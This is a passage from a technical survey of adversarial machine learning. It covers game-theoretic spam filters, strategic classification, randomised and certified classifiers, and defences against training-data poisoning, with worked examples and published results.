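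The second experiment tested the filters on real mail that arrived after the training emails. Brückner and colleagues divided the later mail in each collection into 20 successive periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 of them and significantly worse in 5. Against a worst-case method based on Globerson and Roweis's deletion game, the counts were 57 and 5. The methods differed little on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, presumably because the mail hardly changed in that time.

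These results are better evidence than the first experiment because real spammers wrote the later spam. But they wrote it to get past other filters, so the results show that the method copes with several years of change, but not that it holds up once spammers respond to it. The method's advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and Brückner and colleagues recommend it for small and medium-sized samples. Training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter.

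### When the attacker sees the filter first

A spammer can often find out how a filter behaves before sending anything that matters, for example by opening an account with the provider and mailing it trial messages. To model this, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the designer commit to a filter first. The designer's problem then has two levels:

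minimise over w: designer's cost(w, x′)
where x′ minimises: attacker's cost(w, x′)

The attacker solves the lower problem for a known filter. The designer solves the upper problem by predicting the attacker's response to each possible w. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the designer assumes the attacker will choose the most harmful one.

Two-level problems are hard to solve in general, even when all the formulas are linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplified this one by using the squared distance in the attacker's penalty, which makes the attacker's best response move every email in a straight line against the weights, x′ᵢ = xᵢ − tᵢw. The only unknown is how far each email moves, so one equation per email can replace the lower problem. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, though it may find only a local optimum.

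In the simplest version, the attacker's loss is the score. If all emails count equally, every email moves by the same amount, and its score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. The squared weights of the original six-word filter add up to 38, and those of the evenly weighted one add up to 24. With ρ_A at 16, the attacker would lower scores by about 2.4 on the first filter and 1.5 on the second. The designer allows for this by requiring spam to clear the decision boundary by a wider margin than legitimate mail. Support vector machines with uneven margins already worked this way, so the game justifies an existing method.

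The group repeated the test on later mail from the same four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter, which used a logistic loss for the attacker, beat ordinary logistic regression by 57 comparisons to 5. It beat the equilibrium filter from the simultaneous game by only 16 to 14. A third version, which assumed an attacker who wants to do the most damage, beat ordinary logistic regression by 29 to 0 but lost to the best Stackelberg filter by 48 to 9. On this mail, a realistic description of what the attacker wants made more difference than the order of moves.

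Which order fits depends on what each side can find out:

- The designer moves first if the attacker can inspect or probe the classifier, as with open-source filters, detectors that run on customers' own machines and services that anyone can query.
- The players move simultaneously if the designer keeps the classifier secret and the attacker can't try it out. Email providers and card companies do not publish full details of their defences, but secrecy alone is not enough if the attacker can probe them.
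- A classifier that retrains regularly on recent data is closer to a series of simultaneous games.
- The attacker moves first if the designer learns what the new attack looks like before training. The designer then faces an ordinary learning problem.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker's best response is then whatever raises the designer's loss L the most, and the two levels collapse into

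minimise over w: [ max over permitted x′ of L(w, x′) ]

This is the min-max problem that adversarial training tries to solve. There, a perturbation set replaces the penalty on changes, so the attacker can make any change inside the set without penalty and none outside it. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) found a similar link for games in which the designer and attacker choose simultaneously. If their losses are exact opposites and the game has a unique equilibrium, that equilibrium is the min-max solution of a single combined objective, even though their penalties are not opposites.

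The threshold example shows that the zero-sum assumption can lead a designer to block more legitimate mail than necessary. A designer who assumes that spammers will always lower a score by up to 3 units, whatever the cost, sets the threshold just below 2 and blocks half of legitimate mail. If each unit costs the spammer 2, blocking 12.5% would have been enough. But the stricter threshold also stops a saboteur who would spend more on a disguise than delivery is worth. For a designer who knows nothing about the attacker's aims, the min-max solution gives the lowest guaranteed limit on the damage.

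### Applicants who adjust to a rule

People who apply for loans, jobs or university places also change what they submit to a classifier, and most of them are not attackers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this as a Stackelberg game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant, who knows the rule, changes an applicant's features at a cost. Jury wants to classify applicants by their original features.

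For example, suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 5. A loan is worth 2 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 1 per unit. If the lender sets the bar at 5, everyone with a score above 3 finds it worthwhile to reach it. If the bar is at 7, only those who started at 5 or more find it worthwhile, so the lender accepts exactly the right people. But an applicant who started at 5.5, and was therefore already qualified, has to spend 1.5 to reach 7. Honest applicants are accepted here because they adapt, unlike the honest senders in the spam example, who did not adapt and were blocked.

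*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) separates two measures of this harm. One is the effort qualified people actually make, and the other is the social burden, the least effort they would need to be accepted. If the loan were worth only 1 to the applicant at 5.5, that person would make no effort, but the burden would still be 1.5.

Some adjustments are real improvements. Paying off debts raises an applicant's score and makes the applicant a safer borrower, while hiding them only raises the score. A lender would want to discourage only the hiding, but the original game treats both as manipulation because it measures Jury's accuracy against the applicant's class before the change. Similarly, the sender of a legitimate newsletter might drop a misleading subject line to avoid being taken for a spammer, which is also a real improvement.

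Hardt and colleagues proved that the best rule is a threshold when the costs of changing features are "separable". This assumption implies that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls unrealistic. The implication is plausible for a single score, which anyone can lower for free. It is much less plausible when one applicant has a higher income and another has more savings, since neither could match the other's features for free. The 2020 paper allows more general costs and applicants who want different outcomes.

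Even when the costs are known, the designer may be unable to compute the best rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies models whose use changes the data they are applied to, notes that finding the global optimum in strategic classification is computationally intractable, so it defines a local optimum as a more modest goal.

### Wrong guesses about the attacker

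A designer who uses any of these games has to estimate the attacker's costs. In the threshold example, a designer who believes that disguise costs 2 per unit sets the threshold just below 3.5. If it really costs 1, the spammer spends about 1.5 to gain 3, so the filter stops no spam and still blocks an eighth of legitimate mail. If the designer instead believes the cost is 1 when it is really 2, the filter stops the spam but blocks half of legitimate mail when blocking an eighth would be enough.

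Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the attacker's penalty parameter, ρ_A, from data. They trained filters on old mail with different values of ρ_A and compared them on somewhat newer mail, which they expected to reflect how spammers had been changing their emails. The value of ρ_A made almost no difference on the newer mail, though it mattered more on the later test mail. They concluded that ρ_A is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or some other knowledge of the senders. In the remaining experiments, they used one fixed value of ρ_A for all four collections. The designer's penalty parameter, ρ_D, was easier to tune by comparing filters on newer mail.

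Attackers may also fail to optimise, or may optimise something else. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) tested classifiers designed as game strategies against an attacker who doesn't follow the assumed cost function. Their simulated attacker knew the classifier and lowered the score of each malicious input as much as possible within a fixed distance, ignoring the cost function. They compared an ordinary support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues' equilibrium version, the worst-case deletion method and a new method in which both players choose at random.

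Rota Bulò and colleagues first used pairs of handwritten digits, with one digit in each pair as the malicious class, and set every classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate inputs. The equilibrium version was more robust than the ordinary support vector machine on both pairs. On one pair, the worst-case method was more robust than the equilibrium version, even though it was designed for deleted features and not for the small shifts that this attacker made. The new method roughly matched the better of the equilibrium and worst-case methods on each pair. They also report that the new method improved the tradeoff between detection and false alarms on spam and malicious PDF files.

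The group chose the settings of every method, including those of the assumed attacker, by how well the resulting classifier withstood attacks of increasing strength on separate validation data. Although the attacker in the final test departed from the cost functions used in training, the designer had already tuned the classifiers against simulated attacks, which isn't possible for a trick that a spammer has yet to invent.

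Rota Bulò and colleagues also argue that requiring a unique equilibrium can make a classifier worse. The designer can guarantee uniqueness by increasing either penalty. A stronger penalty on the weights makes the classifier less able to fit a tight boundary around the legitimate class. A stronger penalty on the attacker makes the simulated attacks so mild that training does little to tighten that boundary. Either way, real attackers need fewer changes to cross it.

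In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer advised against relying on a Nash equilibrium unless it is unique and the attacker is rational and has no information about the classifier. They noted that real spammers may follow rules of thumb based on past experience and experiments with the filter. Their Stackelberg version doesn't need a unique equilibrium or an uninformed attacker, but the designer still has to predict the attacker's response, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the assumed costs.

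## Randomised classifiers and proved guarantees

In the threshold game, no pair of fixed choices was stable, because each player could gain by responding to the other. A designer can avoid this problem by picking the classifier at random, so the attacker doesn't know which one will judge a given input. Randomness can also provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy. If a classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote, small changes to the input shift the vote only slightly. The designer can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer.

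### Choosing a detector at random

Suppose a spammer has two disguises and the designer has two detectors, which catch the following shares of disguised emails:

| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 20% |
| Detector B | 30% | 90% |

A spammer who knows the filter uses A will choose disguise 2, and A will catch 20% of the emails. Against B, the spammer will choose disguise 1, and B will catch 30%. With a single known detector, the designer can therefore guarantee no more than 30%.

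If the designer uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the filter catches a share 0.3 + 0.7p of emails with disguise 1 and 0.9 − 0.7p of emails with disguise 2. At p = 3/7, it catches 60% of either, and even a spammer who knows the probabilities can't lower that rate. If the spammer uses each disguise half the time, both detectors catch 60%, so neither the designer nor the spammer can do better by changing strategy. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, where "mixed" means that the players choose at random.

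Flagging a message when either detector raises an alarm would catch more spam than picking one detector at random. But if each detector flags 1% of legitimate mail, using both could flag up to 2%, while picking one at random flags 1%.

The 60% applies to a single attempt. If the filter draws a new detector for every email and the outcomes are independent, a spammer who sends the same pitch three times gets at least one copy through with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. Drawing one detector and keeping it doesn't solve this. A never misses disguise 1, so once an email with that disguise gets through, the spammer knows the filter is using B and can stick with disguise 1. The gain from randomising therefore depends on limiting attempts, for example by blocking a sender after the first email caught.

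It also depends on the detectors having different weaknesses. If a third disguise got past each of A and B 90% of the time, the filter would catch only 10% of it, whatever the probabilities of choosing each detector.

### A spam filter with a hundred sets of weights

In 2008, Biggio and colleagues analysed choosing a classifier at random within the game of Dalvi and colleagues, where the spammer alters an email only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. In their example, delivery is worth 5, and the changes needed to pass a filter cost 3 if it is lenient and 6 if it is strict. A spammer who knows that the lenient filter is in use makes the changes needed to pass it, for a net gain of 2. If the two filters are equally likely, those changes bring an expected 2.5 for a cost of 3, and the changes that pass both filters bring 5 for a cost of 6. Neither is worthwhile, so the spammer sends the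 email unaltered, and even the lenient filter catches it.

They tested the idea on SpamAssassin and the TREC 2007 emails. They computed 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's 619 tests, training each set on a different random sample of 1,000 emails, and assumed that the filter uses one set chosen uniformly at random. Their simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower the score of any test. It gained 5 for each delivered email, minus the amount by which it had lowered the scores.

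| | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.97% |
| Spammer knows which weights are in use | 19.55% |
| Spammer knows only the 100 possibilities | 11.21% |

False alarms stayed at 0.69% throughout, since the spammer didn't alter legitimate mail. SpamAssassin's default weights missed 9.78% of unaltered spam but raised false alarms on only 0.15% of legitimate mail, so comparing results within the table is more informative than comparing them with the default filter's.

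The simulated spammer had more freedom than a real one, who would have to write an email that produces the desired scores. But each spam email got only one attempt, which favours the designer. A designer who picks one of the 100 sets and keeps it secret gets the same protection as one who draws a new set for each email, until spammers work out which set it is. Biggio and colleagues warned that more randomness isn't always better, because a designer who varies the filter too much will sometimes use a poor one.

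### Games in which both players randomise

Rota Bulò and colleagues added randomness to the simultaneous game of Brückner and colleagues. In their randomised prediction games, the designer picks a mean and a spread for every weight of the classifier, and the attacker does the same for every feature of every training example. Each player tries to minimise their own expected loss. At least one equilibrium exists if the means and spreads are bounded, the expected losses vary continuously, and each player's loss is quasi-convex in that player's own choice, meaning roughly that it has a single valley.

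In the final tests, the attacker did not follow the costs assumed in training. The results on handwritten digits were mixed, as described in the previous section, but the methods differed more clearly on spam and PDF files. On spam, with 1,000 words as features, only the randomised game and the worst-case deletion method improved on an ordinary support vector machine under attack, while the deterministic equilibrium method did not. On malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, the same two methods were much more robust than the others but detected slightly less malware when there was no attack.

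The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly, so these gains can't come from hiding the classifier. For spam, Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute them to the classifier's weights, which were more even than those of the other two methods. More generally, they argue that training against a randomised opponent makes the classifier enclose the legitimate class more tightly, so an attacker has to imitate legitimate inputs. In the digit tests, altered images that fooled the robust classifiers did look more like the digit they were meant to pass for. The researchers leave open why randomising in training should have this effect.

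### Whether a random choice can beat every fixed classifier

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether a fixed classifier could ever be the best possible defence. They studied a zero-sum game in which the attacker may move each input by a limited distance but incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved.

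They proved that this game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. A strip beside the boundary then contains no untouched inputs of its original class, so the designer does better by giving the whole strip the other label. That moves the boundary, and the attacker then does better with a different attack. Without the penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave any input alone, and a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker moves every input towards the boundary and the designer can do nothing about it.

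They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does strictly better against the attacker's best response. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one trained to handle the best attack on the first. The second classifier creates new openings for attack, but attacks on either one now work only part of the time.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by sending a random 80% of inputs to an adversarially trained network and the other 20% to a second network trained on images that fooled the first. The mixture classified 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone. Under a multi-step attack that allowed changes of up to 8 levels, the mixture scored 55% and adversarial training alone scored 42%.

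The 55% is almost certainly too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is no more robust than the one used for comparison, it gets at most 42% of the attacked images right. Even if the second network made no mistakes, the mixture would then score at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. Under another attack, at the largest distance tested, the same calculation gives at most 48%, while the reported figure is 53%. The attacks used in the test were therefore weaker than a simpler one that was already available. These figures don't affect the theorem, which concerns an ideal second classifier, and *Randomization matters* does not claim a guarantee for the trained mixture.

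In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the lowest error rate the designer can guarantee or approach by randomising equals the highest error rate the attacker can force without seeing the designer's choice. Approximate equilibria therefore exist under mild conditions on the loss, and an exact one exists whenever the designer chooses among a finite number of classifiers. But they note that a fixed classifier can do as well as a random one when the classes are far enough apart. In their CIFAR-10 tests, mixtures of adversarially trained networks beat a single one by little more than 1%, and training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

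Randomising can help in theory, and for some problems it must, but the gain demonstrated on images is small. The harm it can do is also limited, because for any input, the best attack on a mixture can't do more damage than the average of the best attacks on each member. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) concludes that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member. It also constructs an example in which averaging the scores of two classifiers produces a classifier less robust than either.

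### Attacks that aim at the average

The main objection to randomised defences is that an attacker who knows the probabilities can look for a change that works on most draws, even without knowing the next one.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed a defence that resizes each image slightly at random and places it at a random position within a larger black frame. The results looked excellent when the attacker prepared the images against the undefended network. Adding the random layers raised accuracy under one such attack from 0% to 98.3%. The paper also tested an attack optimised against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. It dismissed an attack on many more of them as computationally impossible.

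*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that such an attack was possible and that it defeated the defence. The attacker doesn't have to try all of the about 12,500 combinations of size and position at every step. They can draw some at random, average their gradients, and move the image in the direction that does the most damage on average. The defence failed because the same altered image could fool the network at nearly any size and position, like the third disguise in the example of detectors A and B. The 60% guarantee in that example isn't undermined by this attack, because it already holds against a spammer who knows the probabilities and picks the best disguise against them.

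Attacking the average properly can be difficult, though, and a poor attempt makes a randomised defence look stronger than it is. Meunier and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with two classifiers whose scores are −x − ½ and x − ½. Both correctly label an input at x = 0 as −1. Moving it to 1 fools the second classifier and moving it to −1 fools the first, so either change works half the time. But the two scores add up to −1 everywhere, so the average score has zero gradient, and an attacker who follows that gradient leaves the input where it is. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that the standard adaptive attack is unreliable against mixtures for this kind of reason. It argues that attacks should instead be guaranteed to find a damaging change to an input that every member classifies correctly, if such a change exists.

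A random classifier has another drawback when its decisions affect people, since it might accept an application one day and reject the same one the next. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making the random draws once, in advance, and always answering with their majority vote, which gives a fixed classifier. With high probability, its error under attack is closely related to the random one's if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For the 17³⁰⁷² altered versions of a small image, the natural logarithm is about 8,700.

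### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing also relies on a vote, but it uses the vote to prove certified robustness for each individual answer, meaning that no change within a stated perturbation set can alter the classifier's output. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the network, the amount of noise and the whole procedure.

Others had proposed smoothing before, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee that the vote alone can support. The smoothed classifier's answer for an input x is the class that an ordinary network, the base classifier, is most likely to give when someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value. Suppose the base classifier gives the leading class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability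 at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within the Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

To see why this holds, consider what happens when an attacker shifts the input. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but a small shift leaves most of the new cloud overlapping the old one. The designer knows only that the base classifier gives the right answer on 90% of the old cloud and has to assume the least favourable arrangement of the other 10%. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst arrangement is a straight boundary at right angles to the shift, with all the wrong answers on the side towards which the attacker moves. After a shift of length d, the probability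 of the right answer is then still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example, a shift of 0.5 could reduce this probability from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the vote might change. A classifier that used only one noisy copy could be wrong 39% of the time after the shorter shift, but the smoothed classifier's answer would be the same as before. Nothing in the argument depends on how the base classifier works, so it can be a network of any size.

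The designer can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated:

1. Train the base classifier on images with the same kind of noise added, since networks trained only on clean images often fail on noisy ones.
2. Run 100 noisy copies of the input through it and note the most common class.
3. Run another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
4. From the count, calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 − p_A as the upper limit for p_B.
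5. If the lower limit is above one half, report the class and the radius, which is now σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, give no answer.

The certificate is therefore a proof with at most a 0.1% chance of error from sampling. An attacker can't raise that chance if the designer draws the noise after receiving the input.

### What the proof costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a proof that covers at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, choosing the best of several noise levels for each radius. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1 would let an attacker change one brightness value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

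| Radius | Accuracy without attack or certificate | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These figures show what was already possible in 2019 and are not an estimate of today's best result. They also show the tradeoff σ controls. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes.

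The certified sets are also small compared with the perturbation set of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Shifting all 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, and the same shift moves a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph about 12. To cover every such change to the photograph, a smoothed classifier would need a certified radius of about 12, four times the largest in the table. Robust accuracies from the leaderboard and certified accuracies therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, and a designer can't rank defences by comparing them directly.

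Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. Taking more samples does little to enlarge the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the designer can certify a radius of only about 4σ. Labelling an image without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies this fell to 1%.

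An attacker can exploit a classifier that is allowed to give no answer. A change slightly smaller than R can bring two classes close to a tie without changing which one leads, and the classifier will then often return no answer. If a person has to check every undecided input, enough of these inputs could overwhelm the system even though it never gives a wrong label.

### Certificates without sampling

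For a linear classifier, the designer can prove robustness with simple arithmetic. In the evenly weighted six-word filter, for example, changing one word lowers an email's score by at most 2. If an email scores more than 2, the filter will still flag it after the spammer changes any one word.

Neural networks are harder to verify because the effect of one change depends on the others. Cohen and colleagues divide the verification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method translates the network into a large set of logical or linear constraints, then either finds a change that alters the label or proves that none exists. By 2019, these methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, but only if the training limited what the networks could learn.

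Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify an input that is safe. Many work through the network one layer at a time and calculate a range that must contain each internal value. These ranges can become too wide when the calculation doesn't fully account for how values depend on each other. Suppose two internal values both equal an input that may lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but the two ranges alone only guarantee that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, this excess can grow until the method can no longer rule out a change of label. Training the network to keep the ranges narrow helps, but it also restricts the network.

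As of 2019, no conservative method that examines the network around a particular input had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. On smaller images, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three deterministic methods. Smoothing with a large network certified more images than the strongest of the three at every radius, and smoothing with the same small architecture did so at all but the smallest radii. However, the deterministic methods' proofs involve no sampling error and don't need thousands of noisy copies.

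### Certificates for text and program files

Adding a small amount of noise to a brightness value makes sense, but adding it to a word does not. Smoothing doesn't require normal noise, however. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general version in which the designer may use any random alteration, provided there is a limit on how far an attacker's change can shift the distribution of altered inputs. (Its own subject is changes to training labels, which belong to the next section.)

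For text, the designer could show the base classifier only a random selection of the words. Suppose an email has 100 words, each vote uses 10 of them, and 80% of the votes are for spam. If the spammer replaces three words, the chance that a selection of 10 includes at least one of them is 27%. All other selections are unchanged, so at least 80% − 27% = 53% of the votes must still be for spam. The filter will therefore flag the email whichever three words the spammer replaces and whatever the new words are. With four replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to 45%, so the proof no longer holds.

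The same calculation works for a program file if the designer treats blocks of code as words, but two difficulties are more serious there. The malicious part may be a small fraction of the file, so most random selections would miss it and count as votes for "legitimate". The calculation also covers only replacements, while adding content is usually the easiest way to alter a PDF or an app without breaking it. Adding harmless blocks changes the number of blocks from which each selection is drawn, so the designer would need a separate proof for additions, and that proof would have to limit how much the attacker may add.

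### Changes beyond the certified set

A certificate gives no protection against changes outside its perturbation set. For a smoothed linear classifier, the attacker can always change the label by going just beyond the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network and changed the labels of some photographs at 1.5 times the certified radius. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can move it much further than that in Euclidean distance, although a person would hardly notice. A later section discusses such mismatches between what the designer measures and what the attacker can do.

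A certificate also applies to the input the classifier receives, which may not be the original. If an attacker changes an image by more than the certified radius, the altered image can land deep inside the region of a wrong class. The smoothed classifier will then give the wrong label and correctly certify that no small further change would alter it. A large radius shows only that the label is stable, so a system that takes it as evidence of an untampered input will accept some of the most heavily altered images.

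## Defending the training data

The certificates in the previous section cover changes made to an input after training. An attacker who can influence the training data may also corrupt the classifier before sending any disguised input. This is possible wherever a system retrains on data it collects in use.

Careful labelling does not stop attackers from poisoning the training data. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains its spam filter every week on everyone's mail. As in the earlier example of spam that repeats the word "seminar", the attacker's emails really are spam, so a person who labels them as spam is correct. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes gives the attacker less opportunity, but they may still be able to get emails into the training data by writing ones that the current filter gets wrong.

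### An intrusion detector that learns from live traffic

Some intrusion detectors compare network traffic with a list of known intrusions, so they miss new ones. Others learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything different. These detectors train on unlabelled live traffic. The operator can first remove known intrusions from it, but an attacker can send harmless packets that resemble a planned intrusion in the features the detector reads. Because these packets do no harm, the operator's check leaves them in the training data.

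Biggio and colleagues used such a detector as the third example of their 2014 framework. It was a one-class support vector machine whose input was the frequency of each of the 256 possible byte values in a packet's contents. They trained it on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day of a web server's traffic and tested it on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 malicious samples. They then added poisoned packets to the training data until these made up half of it. The simulated attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not its settings.

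The designer had to choose γ, which sets how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. Without poisoned data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, so an ordinary test would have favoured it. Performance at γ = 0.5 dropped as soon as poisoned data was added, and it was the worse setting by the time that data made up about 1% of the training set. At γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30%, and then declined only slightly.

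The difference comes from how many training packets affect each score. The similarity exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) falls to one half at a distance of 1.2 when γ is 0.5, and at 8.3 when γ is 0.01. At γ = 0.5, the score has a separate peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, so the detector accepts intrusions near them. At γ = 0.01, thousands of legitimate packets contribute to every score and outweigh a few hundred poisoned ones.

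One percent of this training set is about 200 packets. The server received 1.7 million legitimate packets in five days, or on average 20,000 in under an hour and a half, and an attacker could easily send 200 in that time. The simulation was harsh in another respect, since the poisoned packets had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test. Still, the wide setting reduced accuracy so little that Biggio and colleagues recommend it unless the designer can rule out poisoning of more than 1% of the training data.

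A smoother classifier isn't always safer. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that a stronger penalty on the weights of a linear spam filter can make poisoning more damaging, because the filter becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that a small amount of well-chosen training data can seriously damage a standard learning algorithm, and many later defences respond to it. The most obvious defence is to find and remove the poisoned examples before training.

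One way to defend the training data is to measure how much harm each example does. Nelson and colleagues tried this on the SpamBayes filter in 2008. They trained the filter on 20 emails, trained it again with one candidate email added, and compared the errors on 50 other emails, averaging over five trials. They tested this against an attack meant to make the filter block legitimate mail in general. Each poisoned email reduced the average number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures removed all the poisoned emails and no others.

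The same check failed when the attacker wanted to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. These poisoned emails harm only messages that resemble the target, and the designer has no such message to test on. When the attacker added 300 emails to a training set of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the targets.

Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating the filter's thresholds each time they retrained it, expecting poisoning to raise all the scores but leave their order much the same. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training emails were poisoned.

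Another approach, which takes less computation, is to discard outliers. Koh and colleagues tested five common filters, including ones that remove examples far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or poorly fitted by a first round of training. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Existing attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, failed against them. Attacks adapted to the filters raised the error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24%, with only 3% poisoned data. The error on film reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

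These filters work well against independent errors. But the designer works out what is normal from data that already contain the poisoned examples, and an attacker can coordinate those examples so that none stands out. However, the attacker in the tests knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the designer used a different learning algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the filter based on poor fit worked better. A person reading the emails might also have noticed something odd, though Koh and colleagues were concerned with collections too large for anyone to read.

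### Robust statistics

Robust statistics offers estimates, such as the median, that a small amount of bad data cannot move far. If 99 training examples pull a weight up or down by small amounts that cancel out, and one example pulls it up by 100, the average pull is about 1 but the median stays near zero. A classifier with thousands of weights is harder to protect because shifts that look harmless in each weight can add up to a large one. With most simple methods, the possible error grows with the number of weights.

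Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a method that avoids this growth:

1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. For each training example, calculate the gradient of its loss, which shows how hard and in which direction the example pulls on the weights.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary the most.
4. Score each example by the square of its pull along that direction, measured from the average pull.
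5. If the scores are too high overall, remove some of the examples with the highest scores and start again.

Poisoned examples can move the weights far only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. That shared direction makes the examples easier to find from their gradients, although coordination can hide them from a filter that looks for isolated points.

Diakonikolas and colleagues included the attacks of Koh and colleagues in their tests. On a collection of spam and ordinary email with 1% poisoned data, their method had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other outlier filters they tried. The attack still more than doubled their method's error, which was 3% without poisoned data.

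The method also guarantees that training ends near a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the true average loss, provided that at most a share ε of the data is bad and the gradients of the clean examples have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. The gradient of that loss is then at most proportional to σ√ε, however many weights there are. The guarantee is weak when the clean data contain many extreme examples, since σ is then large. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that such guarantees concern average loss and do not cover any specific input, so an attacker who targets a single future email may succeed without violating them.

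### Outvoting the poisoned examples

A designer can limit how many classifiers the poisoned examples affect, instead of trying to find them. Bagging trains each classifier on a different random sample of the training data. It made some spam filters harder to evade, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* that it should also help against poisoning. They regarded poisoned examples as a kind of outlier, and earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the designer draws the most outlying examples less often. They tested the idea on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

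Bagging dilutes poisoned examples more than it confines them to a few classifiers. If each sample is as large as the original training set, a single poisoned example appears in about 63% of the samples. With five poisoned examples, more than 99% of the samples contain at least one. Drawing outliers less often helps only if the poisoned examples look like outliers, and Koh and colleagues later showed that they don't have to.

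Levine and Feizi removed the overlap by training each model on a separate part of the data. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds an example cannot move the others. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. The models then vote on each input. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

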